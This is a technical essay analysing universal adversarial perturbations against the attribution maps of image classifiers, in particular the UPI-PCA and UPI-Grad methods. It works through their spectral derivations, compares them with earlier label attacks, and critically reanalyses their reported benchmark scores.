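$M$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$, which it only lengthens or shortens. If their eigenvalues are $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$, then $\delta^\top M\delta=\sum_k\mu_k(v_k^\top\delta)^2$. Since $\mu_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, $\delta=\pm\varepsilon v_1$ maximizes this sum within the budget. The eigenvectors of $G^\top G$ are the right singular vectors of $G$. The printed proof has $GG^\top$ instead of $G^\top G$, but with gradients as rows, $GG^\top$ has one row and column per image, so it can't multiply a perturbation.

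Take three images and two pixels, with gradients $(3,0)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(2,1)$. Then

$$G^\top G=\begin{pmatrix}17&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

so the top singular vector is $(1,0)$. The mean of the gradients is $(1,\,0.67)$, which points somewhere else. For a perturbation of length 1, the two directions compare as follows:

| Direction | Slopes for the three images | Average slope | Average squared slope |
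|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient, (0.83, 0.55) | 2.50, −1.11, 2.22 | 1.20 | 4.13 |
| Top singular vector, (1, 0) | 3, −2, 2 | 1.00 | 5.67 |

The first entries of the second and third gradients cancel in the mean but reinforce each other once squared. (Ordinary principal component analysis would subtract the mean from every row first; UPI-PCA does not.)

Power iteration finds the top singular vector by starting with a vector, multiplying it by $G^\top G$, scaling the result to length 1, and repeating. From $(0.10,\,1.00)$, the example goes to $(0.65,\,0.76)$, then $(0.99,\,0.14)$, then $(1.00,\,0.02)$. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the first entry by 17 and the second by 2, so the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of 8.5. Convergence is slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close. The method fails if the starting vector has no component along the top singular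 vector, but this almost never happens with a random start.

For Tiny-ImageNet, $G^\top G$ would have about 151 million entries, but we can multiply it by $\delta$ without computing the matrix itself. Since $G^\top G\delta=\sum_i(g_i^\top\delta)\,g_i$, we find each image's slope, $g_i^\top\delta$, and add up the gradients weighted by these slopes.

### What UPI-PCA actually computes

UPI-PCA starts from Gaussian noise and repeats four steps for each minibatch $B$:

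1. Draw one noise vector $z$.
2. For each image in the minibatch, compute $G_i=\nabla_z\|I(x_i)-I(x_i+z)\|_2^2$.
3. Update $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}(\delta^\top G_i)\,G_i$.
4. Shrink $\delta$ if it exceeds the budget.

Step 3 is a form of power iteration that adds a small multiple of the new vector to the old one, so that no single minibatch determines the direction. UPI-PCA computes its gradients at $x_i+z$, whereas UPI-Grad computes them at $x_i+z+\delta$. UPI-PCA therefore never measures the effect of the perturbation it is building, and uses only gradients from within noise distance of the original images.

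Step 2 uses a single draw of noise, while Proposition 2 requires the average over all draws. A short calculation, which Oskouie and Farnia don't give, shows that this difference is essential. Suppose each map is linear near its image, with Jacobian $J_i$. The squared distance is then $\|J_iz\|_2^2$, and the sampled gradient is $G_i=2J_i^\top J_iz$. Its average is zero because $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely and give opposite gradients. The matrix $G$ of Proposition 2 is therefore zero, so it doesn't favor any direction.

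The update in step 3 is quadratic in $G_i$, so opposite draws no longer cancel. Since $\mathbb E[zz^\top]$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix,

$$\mathbb E_z\bigl[G_iG_i^\top\bigr]=4\sigma^2\,(J_i^\top J_i)^2 .$$

On average, step 3 therefore multiplies $\delta$ by the identity matrix plus $4\alpha\sigma^2$ times the mean of $(J_i^\top J_i)^2$ over the images. UPI-PCA converges towards the top eigenvector of that mean, and it works because it doesn't compute the average that the proposition calls for.

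Real maps curve, so $g_i$ is small but not exactly zero. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the averaged gradient was 0.0003 and a single draw typically gave 0.02. An attacker would therefore have to average about 4,400 draws per image before the true average influenced the update as much as the remaining noise did. From that point, the search would increasingly follow the maps' higher-order terms, which may not favour the same direction.

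For small perturbations, the ideal target would be the mean of $J_i^\top J_i$ without the square, because $\delta^\top J_i^\top J_i\delta$ is the squared change in map $i$. Squaring makes no difference for a single image, since a matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors. With several images, squaring gives extra weight to the most sensitive ones. In the two-image example used earlier for UPI-Grad, the best direction was $(0.95,\,0.32)$, with an average squared change of 3. The squared matrices give $(0.97,\,0.25)$ and an average of 2.99, only slightly less.

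Larger losses are possible. Suppose the squared change is $5\delta_1^2$ for one image and $\delta_2^2$ for each of nine others. Using a budget of 1 on pixel 2 changes nine maps and gives an average squared change of 0.9. But the mean of the squared matrices has diagonal entries of 2.5 for pixel 1 and 0.9 for pixel 2, so UPI-PCA chooses pixel 1. This changes only one map and gives an average of 0.5. While $\delta$ is small, UPI-Grad follows the mean of $J_i^\top J_i$, so it would tend towards pixel 2.

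The square also makes the search slow, since halving the noise cuts the update to a quarter. With $\sigma=0.01$ and a step size of 0.5, UPI-PCA would lengthen $\delta$ by about 0.2% a step in the two-image example. At that rate, $\delta$ would take about 2,100 steps to grow from a length of 0.01 to 1, while UPI-Grad would need about four. If UPI-PCA stops too early, its output is still mostly the random starting noise, and scaling that up to the full budget doesn't improve its direction. A much larger step size would avoid the problem, but the first version of the paper doesn't give the step size used for UPI-PCA.

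### One multiplier after all

The finished attack adds the same $\delta$ to every image, although the reformulated problem allowed a separate multiplier for each image, which set the sign and size of its perturbation.

If the distances really had the slopes in the three-image example, a common perturbation along $(1,0)$ would reduce the second image's map distance, because that image has a slope of −2 in this direction and would need a negative multiplier. To first order, the mean gradient would then be the better choice, with an average slope of 1.20 against 1.00 for $(1,0)$. If the gradients were $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the top singular vector would have an average slope of zero.

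Losing the choice of sign does no harm when the maps are nearly linear around each image, because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ then change a map by the same amount. The sign of a sampled gradient comes from the noise draw rather than the image. The sign of the perturbation matters once it is long enough for the maps to curve. The random start determines which sign UPI-PCA returns. Testing both on a sample of images would take little compute, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

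### Earlier spectral attacks on labels

Oskouie and Farnia took the spectral approach from research on classification UAPs. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, attacked the inside of the network. They chose a hidden layer with output $f(x)$ and looked for one perturbation that disturbs this output for many images, expecting the disturbance to grow through the later layers and change the label. With $A_j$ for the Jacobian of the layer's output at image $x_j$, they solved

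$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p=\varepsilon}\ \sum_j\|A_j\delta\|_q^q .$$

For $p=q=2$, the solution is the leading right singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking all the Jacobians vertically. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead used $p=\infty$, which limits the change to each pixel, and $q=10$, which emphasises the most strongly affected units in the layer. A generalised power iteration handles these norms. They estimated that a matrix this size could take 30 terabytes to store, so they used automatic differentiation to compute only its products with vectors.

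They used 64 images and changes of 10 brightness levels out of 255. The best perturbations changed the predicted label for 52% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. They reported that the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed roughly 3,000 images for similar rates. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later adapted the approach to sparse perturbations, which leave most pixels unchanged.

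Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam first presented a simpler method in 2019 and developed it in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples* (2020). They run an ordinary per-image attack on a few images, scale each perturbation to length 1, stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix, and take its top right-singular vector. The per-image attack can be the gradient of the training loss, the signs of that gradient, or DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the label changes. They call the method SVD-Universal, after the singular value decomposition.

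The table gives its label-change rates on ImageNet, again with 64 images. The percentages in the second column are the perturbation's Euclidean norm relative to that of an average image.

| Method | Perturbation size | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Universal, loss gradients | 4% | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| SVD-Universal, loss gradients | 14% | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| SVD-Universal, DeepFool | 14% | 37% | 33% | 29% |
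| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm | 14% | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | 10 levels per entry | 52% | 60% | 44% |

In the first four rows, a single singular vector seems to do about as well as the older iterative algorithm when both use the same 64 images. Kamath and colleagues treat the hidden-layer perturbation as equivalent to their 4% size, but it is longer. Changing all 150,528 entries by 10 levels gives a Euclidean length of 3,880, about 8% of the average they quote for unscaled images. Khrulkov and Oseledets also chose the layer that worked best. Their attack was still clearly stronger than SVD-Universal at 14%.

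Kamath and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. Let $s$ be the average squared cosine between the singular vector and the per-image attacks. For any threshold $t$ below $\sqrt s$ (a condition they added in a 2022 revision), at least a fraction $(s-t^2)/(1-t^2)$ of images have a cosine of at least $t$ in absolute value. This is a third of the images when $s=t=0.5$. If the boundary between classes is nearly flat close to each image, a perturbation along the singular vector that is $1/t$ times as long as the longest per-image attack crosses the boundary for the images in this fraction whose per-image attack succeeds.

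The proof has the same weakness as UPI-PCA's separate multipliers, because different images may need different signs. An absolute cosine above $t$ shows only that either the vector or its opposite changes an image's label. A universal perturbation has one sign for all images, so the proof guarantees only that the better sign achieves at least half the stated rate. A second theorem shows that the number of images needed grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels if the top eigenvalue is clearly separated from the next. In the experiments, 64 images worked as well as 1,024.

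Both older methods avoid the extra weight that UPI-PCA gives to sensitive images. SVD-Universal scales every row to length 1, and *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) does the same with gradients in its analysis of spectral attacks. In the ten-image example, such scaling would favour pixel 2 by 0.9 to 0.1. Khrulkov and Oseledets's method, with $p=q=2$ and the attribution map in place of the hidden layer, would maximise $\sum_i\|J_i\delta\|_2^2$, which is the unsquared target. The method needs no noise because it works directly with the change in the map and never differentiates a distance at its minimum. It would still need softplus when the map is the simple gradient of a ReLU network.

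### The FGM and PGD versions

Oskouie and Farnia report results for two versions, UPI-PCA-FGM and UPI-PCA-PGD, without defining either. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step along the gradient. Their introduction describes UPI-PCA as the top singular vector of FGM perturbations, which matches the algorithm above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. UPI-PCA-PGD presumably runs PGD on each image and finds the top singular vector of the resulting perturbations, much as SVD-Universal does with DeepFool.

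If so, the PGD version has an advantage that Proposition 1 doesn't cover. Its rows come from perturbations that the search has tested at full length, where the maps may differ greatly from their linear approximations. It also needs far more computation, with up to 150 gradient steps per row instead of one. But the two versions had similar dissimilarity scores on most networks, so the extra computation seems to have changed the shared direction's effect very little.

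## Why would different images share the same weakness?

UPI-PCA returns a direction even when the images have nothing in common. A universal perturbation works well only if the directions that most change the attribution maps overlap across images. For small perturbations, one number measures that overlap.

### The overlap ratio

Let $A_i=J_i^\top J_i$, where $J_i$ is the map Jacobian of image $i$, and let $\bar A$ be the average of these matrices over $n$ images. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes map $i$ by a squared distance of about $\delta^\top A_i\,\delta$. With a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$, the average squared effects are:

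| Perturbation | Average squared map change |
|---|---|
| Random direction | $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{trace}(\bar A)/d$ |
| Best universal direction | $\varepsilon^2\,\lambda_{\max}(\bar A)$ |
| Best direction for each image | $\varepsilon^2\,\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_{\max}(A_i)$ |

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest eigenvalue. A random direction achieves only the average eigenvalue, because its length spreads over all $d$ dimensions. The overlap ratio compares the universal attack with the per-image attacks:

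$$\rho=\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\bar A)}{\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_{\max}(A_i)},\qquad \frac1n\le\rho\le1 .$$

Both limits on the ratio of the universal effect to the average per-image effect follow from the earlier comparison of the two attacks. The universal effect cannot exceed the average per-image effect. Applying the most sensitive image's best direction to every image achieves at least $1/n$ of that image's effect, and that image's effect is at least the average, so the ratio is at least $1/n$. The ratio is also at least $1/d$, which is the stronger limit when there are more images than pixels.

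Take two CIFAR-10 images whose maps each respond to a single direction, with an eigenvalue of 4. If the angle between the directions is $\theta$, the best universal direction achieves $2(1+|\cos\theta|)$ for a budget of 1:

| Angle between sensitive directions | Random | Universal | Per-image | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (identical) | 0.0013 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.0013 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 90° (perpendicular) | 0.0013 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

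On the images used to compute it, the universal perturbation has about 1,500 times the squared effect of a random one, even when those images' sensitive directions are perpendicular. Beating random noise there is therefore no evidence of a shared weakness. New images are a better test, because if their sensitive directions were unrelated to the old ones, the perturbation would on average do no better than noise. Oskouie and Farnia score their perturbations on test images, so an advantage over noise in their results suggests that the sensitive directions overlap somewhat.

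A high $\rho$ isn't enough by itself. If every map were equally sensitive in all directions, $\rho$ would be 1, but a random perturbation would work as well as the best universal one.

This holds only while the maps respond almost linearly. At larger budgets, the per-image attacks may approach the largest possible distance between two maps while the universal attack's effect can still increase, so the measured effects can be closer together than $\rho$ implies. The ratio also compares squared distances, so a $\rho$ of 0.25 corresponds to a distance ratio of about 0.5. For the simple gradient of a ReLU network, $J_i$ is zero almost everywhere, so the ratio is meaningful only for a smoothed version of the network, such as a copy with softplus in place of ReLU.

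### The same weights for every image

One reason to expect overlap is that a network applies the same weights to every image. The two-layer network from Ghorbani and colleagues' appendix, $S=\sum_jv_j\varphi(w_j^\top x)$ with perpendicular patterns $w_j$, makes this exact. If the patterns have length 1, then for the unnormalised simple gradient

$$A_i=\sum_ja_{ij}^2\,w_jw_j^\top,\qquad a_{ij}=v_j\,\varphi''(w_j^\top x_i).$$

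The patterns are the eigenvectors for every image, and the image determines only how sensitive its map is along each one. If the same pattern dominates for all images, $\rho=1$. If each image is sensitive to just one of ten patterns, and each pattern accounts for a tenth of the images, $\rho=0.1$. On CIFAR-10, the best universal direction would then have a tenth of the per-image effect but about 300 times the effect of a random direction.

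In deeper networks, images no longer share exactly the same weakness, because each image also affects how later layers combine the patterns. But the early layers still respond to the same simple features in every image. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that layers near the input tended to yield stronger classification UAPs, and that several of these perturbations looked like the images that most strongly activate edge-detecting units. Perturbations computed on one network also changed many labels on others, sometimes more than the other network's own perturbation did. They suggest that all these networks learn to detect edges, so adding edge-like noise disrupts any of them.

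### Boundary normals and curvature

Most of the evidence for shared directions comes from attacks on labels, carried out in 2016 and 2017 on networks that are now obsolete. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested one universal perturbation on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Its Euclidean norm was 4% of an average photograph's. It changed 85% of labels, while random vectors of the same norm changed 10%. Its success rate was almost identical on the 10,000 images used to compute it and on 50,000 new ones. With GoogLeNet, 500 images were enough to compute a perturbation that changed over 30% of labels on new images, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories had no example in the sample.

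To find out what the images had in common, researchers computed the smallest perturbation that changed each image's label. Such a perturbation is normal (perpendicular) to the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one class to another. They scaled these normal vectors to length 1 and put them into a matrix. Its singular values fell off quickly, whereas those of random vectors fall off slowly, so the normals lay mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors changed the labels of nearly 38% of images that hadn't been used to find the subspace. The shared subspace therefore explains part of the effect, and the rest comes from the choice of direction within it.

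*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a similarly quick decline for per-image perturbations. The decline was slower in an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, which suggests that how much images share a weakness depends on the network's training as well as on the images.

Shared normals are an incomplete explanation. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the normals lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions and the boundary is flat near each image, a single perturbation in that subspace can change all but a fraction $q$ of the labels, provided it can be either added to or subtracted from each image. It needs to be at most $\sqrt{em}/q$ times as long as the smallest per-image perturbation, whose length they assume is the same for every image. They note that $m$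 usually exceeds the number of classes in deep networks. With $m=1{,}000$ and $q=0.15$, the guaranteed length is about 350 times the smallest perturbation. That is only slightly better than a random vector, which needs about 390 times by the original study's estimates, and much longer than the actual universal perturbation, which needed about 40.

The curvature of the decision boundary explains much of why different images share the same weakness. Suppose an image lies one unit from the boundary and an attacker moves it parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary bends towards the image with curvature $\kappa$, a move of length $t$ brings them closer by about $\kappa t^2/2$, so the image crosses at $t\approx\sqrt{2/\kappa}$, or 10 units for $\kappa=0.02$. Moving in the opposite direction works equally well, so the attacker does not have to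 choose a sign for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this bending positive curvature and prove that if the boundary is positively curved in most directions of a common subspace, a random vector from that subspace is likely to push most images across the boundary. The required length is of order $\kappa^{-1/2}$, plus a term that shrinks as the subspace gains dimensions.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, a small convolutional network. They averaged the Hessians at boundary points near 100 training images and kept the leading eigenvectors. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors changed nearly 85% of labels on new images, and were only a fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to change most labels. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach a comparable rate, and random vectors from the subspace of normals did not reach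 it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the sharing more directly in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. They took the most curved directions at boundary points near 100 training images and extracted the directions these points had most in common. At 1,000 boundary points near unseen images, the boundary was much more curved along these shared directions than along random ones. The leading directions were small, localised stripe patterns, which fits the idea that edge detection is involved. For two networks, the first 200 shared directions contained 64% and 60% of the length of per-image adversarial perturbations, compared with 25% for random vectors, as expected for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions.

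Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network uses these same directions to classify. When they moved CIFAR-10 images along one such direction, the score for "frog" changed in nearly the same way for every starting image, and the network classified a deer with faint diamond stripes as a frog. They also tested images that kept only the components along the most curved directions. In many cases, the networks needed relatively few directions to classify the images about as well as before. If they are right, the overlap results from learning features that apply to many images.

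### What one pattern for many images gives up

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared classification UAPs with per-image perturbations on ResNet-18, both aimed at a chosen class. Parts of the UAPs looked like that class, such as a faint bird's head, and these parts had most of the effect. The UAPs also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas the per-image perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

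Universal perturbations looked more like birds than per-image ones did, but networks learned less from them. Park and colleagues added perturbations aimed at random classes to ordinary photographs, labelled each photograph with the class its perturbation aimed at, and trained new networks on these images, so that only the perturbation reliably indicated the label. On unaltered test photographs from ten classes, networks trained with per-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, and those trained with universal ones reached 23.2%. The features that work for all images thus seem to be a small and rather weak subset of those the network relies on.

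They then varied the number of images that shared a perturbation:

| Images sharing a perturbation | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

Sharing a perturbation between images changes which features it uses as well as how strongly it uses them. If two images only had to split the budget, as in the perpendicular case above, per-image perturbations with half the budget should give about the same accuracy as perturbations shared by pairs. But they gave 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for pairs. Restricting the images to one class raised accuracy only from 23.2% to 23.9%, and restricting them to a single subclass, such as terriers, raised it to 27.1%. So images that look alike to people don't seem to share many more of these features than unrelated images do. However, these accuracies measure how much a new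 network learns from a perturbation, not how far the perturbation moves an attribution map.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) also describes universal perturbations in terms of a few strong features. Sun and colleagues converted the activity in each layer into proportions and computed their entropy, which is low when a few units dominate. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation fed to the network alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that the perturbation's own features override those of the picture. If that also happened under a UPI, the attacked maps of different images should become more similar, which would be easy to check.

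### How many images reveal the direction?

If shifting an image only shifted its explanation map, and shifted images were as common as the originals, $\bar A$ would stay the same under any shift. Every shifted copy of the best universal perturbation would then be equally good, so spectral methods would usually have no single best direction to find. This may also settle a disagreement about how diverse universal perturbations are. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* treats different perturbations for one network as diverse because their normalised inner products are at most 0.1. Park and colleagues doubt that the inner product is the right measure, since the patterns look much alike. Two shifted copies of one stripe pattern can have an inner product near zero and still exploit the same weakness.

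A recent guarantee depends on exactly this point. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, studied neural networks that correct errors in received radio signals. Farnia is one of the paper's authors, and the method closely resembles UPI-PCA. It averages the products $gg^\top$ of the loss gradients and takes the top eigenvector. If $\hat u$ is the direction found from $N$ samples and $u$ is the true one, then with probability at least $1-\eta$

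$$\sin\angle(\hat u,u)\le\frac{4\sqrt2\,L^2}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4d/\eta)}{N}},$$

where $L$ is the largest gradient length and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. For vectors the size of a Tiny-ImageNet picture and a 5% chance of failure, an angle of at most 30 degrees takes about 7,100 samples if $\Delta=L^2/2$ and about 177,000 if $\Delta=L^2/10$. If the gap is zero, the formula guarantees nothing.

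An attacker needs only a strong direction, not necessarily the best one. The same proof limits the error in the averaged matrix regardless of the gap, and the loss in average squared slope is at most twice that error. Attacks on image labels have also worked with as few as 16 images, so the guarantee is probably very cautious. In one of Lei and colleagues' tests, a decoder failed on about one message in 1,500 normally, one in 1,200 with random noise added, and one in 160 with the spectral perturbation.

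### From labels to maps

A perturbation changes an image's label by moving the image across a decision boundary, but it changes the simple gradient only if the score's slopes change. A linear classifier with two classes has the same boundary normal everywhere, so all images share the same weakness to attacks on labels, yet no perturbation can change their gradient maps. A quadratic score has the same second derivatives everywhere, so before normalisation all its maps share exactly the same sensitive directions, even though the gradients can point in a different direction for every image. We can therefore infer little about whether maps share a weakness from evidence about boundary normals.

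The curvature results are more relevant because curvature and changes in the map both depend on the Hessian $H$. For any direction $u$ of length 1, $\|Hu\|_2\ge|u^\top Hu|$, so strong curvature along $u$ guarantees that a small move along $u$ changes the gradient substantially. The shared curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues found are therefore also shared directions of gradient change. However, their result concerns the difference between two class scores at points on the boundary, while an attribution map usually explains one score at the image itself.

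The averaged Hessian can also miss directions that change the maps. If the curvature along $u$ is 2 for one image and −2 for another, the average is zero. The size of the change in a map depends on $H^2$, where the signs disappear, and $\rho$ would be 1 for these two images.

The frog experiment gives a more specific reason to expect different images to share the weakness. Suppose a class score is roughly $G(t)$ plus a term for the rest of the image, where $t$ is the image's component along $u$. Then moving the image a distance $s$ along $u$ changes the unnormalised gradient by $[G'(t+s)-G'(t)]\,u$, regardless of the rest of the image. Jetley and colleagues found that curves like $G$ typically rise or fall on both sides of a turning point, so $G'$ changes sign there and the saliency map changes with it. They also found that saliency maps, like adversarial perturbations, lie largely in the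 directions most useful for classification.

A direction tied to "frog" mainly affects the maps of images that the network labels as frogs. Suppose each class had one sensitive direction, perpendicular to all the others, and every class were equally common and equally sensitive. Then $\rho$ would be 0.1 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. So a strong universal attack on maps needs directions that many classes share, such as edge patterns.

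Attackers can also deliberately change labels without changing attribution maps, as Ning and colleagues do with universal perturbations. The developers of ADV², an earlier per-image attack with the same aim, suggest that this works because an explanation usually covers only part of a classifier's behaviour. Even so, ordinary classification UAPs change attribution maps nearly as much as UPIs do on several networks, so the directions that change labels and those that change maps probably overlap in practice.

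No published study appears to have measured $\rho$ for attribution maps. Oskouie and Farnia report how far their finished perturbations move the maps, but they give no singular values for their gradient matrix. Measuring $\rho$ would take fairly little computation. Averaging $\|J_iz\|_2^2$ over standard Gaussian vectors $z$ estimates the trace. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalues using only products with $J_i$ and $J_i^\top$, which Khrulkov and Oseledets already computed for hidden layers. The universal direction should be computed on one set of images and its effect measured on another, because on the original set even unrelated images give a ratio of at least $1/n$.

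## How far do explanations move, and is the prediction changing instead?

Oskouie and Farnia tested their perturbations on seven networks. They trained VGG-16, a large convolutional network, and MobileNet, a compact one, on both Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For MNIST they trained another MobileNet and two much simpler two-layer networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, meaning each unit receives every output of the layer before it. They attacked the simple gradient and integrated gradients on each network, which makes fourteen comparisons.

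All perturbations for a dataset had the same norm. If that norm is Euclidean, it is equivalent to about 9 grey levels per entry on Tiny-ImageNet and 2 to 4 on the other two datasets. The baselines were Gaussian noise, a classification UAP, and a per-image attack on the map that follows Ghorbani and colleagues' method. The table gives dissimilarity scores averaged over the test images for the two colour datasets. The random column uses one noise pattern for all images, and the columns for UPI-PCA and the per-image attack use the PGD versions.

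| Explanation | Dataset, network | Random | Classification UAP | UPI-PCA | UPI-Grad | Per-image | UPI-Grad's share of the per-image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.407 | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.777 | 52% |
| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.665 | 0.699 | 0.681 | 0.719 | 0.783 | 46% |
| Simple gradient | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.274 | 0.372 | 0.350 | 0.439 | 0.590 | 52% |
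| Simple gradient | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.485 | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.641 | 0.710 | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.277 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.531 | 0.749 | 54% |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.528 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.676 | 0.754 | 65% |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.199 | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.287 | 0.560 | 24% |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.311 | 0.412 | 0.431 | 0.541 | 0.652 | 67% |

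If the original and perturbed maps have the same Euclidean length, these scores can be converted to angles between the maps. A score of 0.407 corresponds to about 23 degrees, 0.598 to about 35 and 0.777 to about 46. Two unrelated signed maps would be about 90 degrees apart and score about 1.41.

### Subtracting the effect of noise

Oskouie and Farnia describe the UPIs as often a little weaker than per-image perturbations. The raw scores fit that description, since 0.598 is 77% of 0.777. But noise alone already scores 0.407, and an attacker needs no optimisation to produce noise. The last column of the table therefore measures both attacks from the random score:

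$$\frac{D_{\text{UPI-Grad}}-D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{per-image}}-D_{\text{random}}}.$$

For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet with the simple gradient, the share is $0.191/0.370$, or 52%. Across the eight rows, it runs from 24% to 69%. The exact figures depend on the scale, because the effects of a perturbation and of noise don't simply add. Squaring the average scores before subtracting gives shares of 16% to 65%. On either scale, one fixed perturbation's gain over noise is typically about half that of the per-image attack.

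UPI-Grad scored higher than both versions of UPI-PCA in all eight rows. This is disappointing because UPI-PCA, the spectral method, was meant to avoid the poor local peaks that might trap UPI-Grad. Even the classification UAP moved the maps further than either version of UPI-PCA in five of the eight rows. UPI-PCA's bias towards the most sensitive images and its slow convergence could partly explain its low scores.

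Integrated gradients changed less than the simple gradient under random noise in every row, but their advantage against the per-image attack was small. For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, switching from the simple gradient to integrated gradients lowered the score under random noise from 0.407 to 0.277, but lowered the per-image score only from 0.777 to 0.749. UPI-Grad's margin over random noise was also larger with integrated gradients in three of the four pairs, all except VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. An explanation map that is stable under random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to a perturbation chosen to change it.

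MobileNet differs because random noise alone moves its maps so far. Its score under random noise on Tiny-ImageNet is 0.665, which is higher than UPI-Grad's score on VGG-16. The per-image attack raises MobileNet's score by only 0.118, and UPI-Grad raises it by 0.054. UPI-PCA raises it by 0.016 in its PGD version and 0.003 in its FGM version, so it disturbs this network's simple-gradient maps barely more than a random pattern of the same size does.

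It is hard to say how reliable such small differences are, because Oskouie and Farnia report no spread between runs for any method, although they averaged ten runs for noise. Scores for noise drawn once for all images and noise drawn separately for each image differ by at most 0.006 across the fourteen comparisons. The two kinds of noise have the same expected score, because neither is fitted to any image, so these differences roughly indicate the error in the averages. A single UPI could vary more, since a search from another random start may reach a different peak.

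### A universal perturbation that beats the per-image attack

The simple-gradient scores on MNIST include a result that would be impossible with perfect optimisation:

| Perturbation | MobileNet | Two-layer convolutional | Two-layer fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.342 | 1.006 | 0.079 |
| Classification UAP | 0.379 | 1.042 | 0.185 |
| UPI-Grad | 0.441 | 1.045 | 0.242 |
| UPI-PCA, PGD version | 0.428 | 1.501 | 0.308 |
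| UPI-PCA, FGM version | 0.428 | 1.275 | 0.358 |
| Per-image, FGM version | 0.549 | 0.911 | 0.334 |
| Per-image, PGD version | 0.566 | 1.024 | 0.324 |

On the two-layer convolutional network, UPI-PCA reached an average dissimilarity score of 1.501 and the per-image attack only 1.024. A per-image attacker could have used the universal perturbation on every image, so the best per-image perturbations must average at least 1.501. The attack optimises the squared distance rather than the dissimilarity score, but both rank perturbations of a single image in the same order, because the score only divides the distance by the fixed size of that image's original map.

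The per-image search therefore fell far short of its optimum. Its FGM version did even worse, scoring 0.911, while noise drawn separately for each image scored 1.012. The step size may be part of the reason. Oskouie and Farnia used a step size of 0.5 for all iterative per-image attacks, which is more than the MNIST budget of 0.39. If each step had that length, it would overshoot, and the search would jump around the edge of the budget instead of settling on a peak.

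UPI-PCA changed only 2% of this network's labels, so label changes cannot explain the score of 1.501. A score above 1.41 requires the new map to point partly in the opposite direction from the original, to have a greater Euclidean length, or both. The length can increase even though the absolute values always add up to 1, because a map that concentrates its importance on fewer pixels is longer. An unrelated map 12% longer than the original would score 1.50.

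Universal perturbations also beat the per-image attack on the fully connected network, by 0.358 to 0.334, and on the convolutional network with integrated gradients, by 0.851 to 0.828. In these cases the per-image search certainly failed to find the best perturbation, and it may have fallen short in other cases without this being visible in the scores. The shares of 24% to 69% would then be too high, and so a poor guide to what an attacker loses by using one perturbation. On the convolutional network, for example, UPI-Grad gained 0.039 over noise, which is more than twice the measured per-image gain of 0.018 but at most 8% of the gain that UPI-PCA showed was possible.

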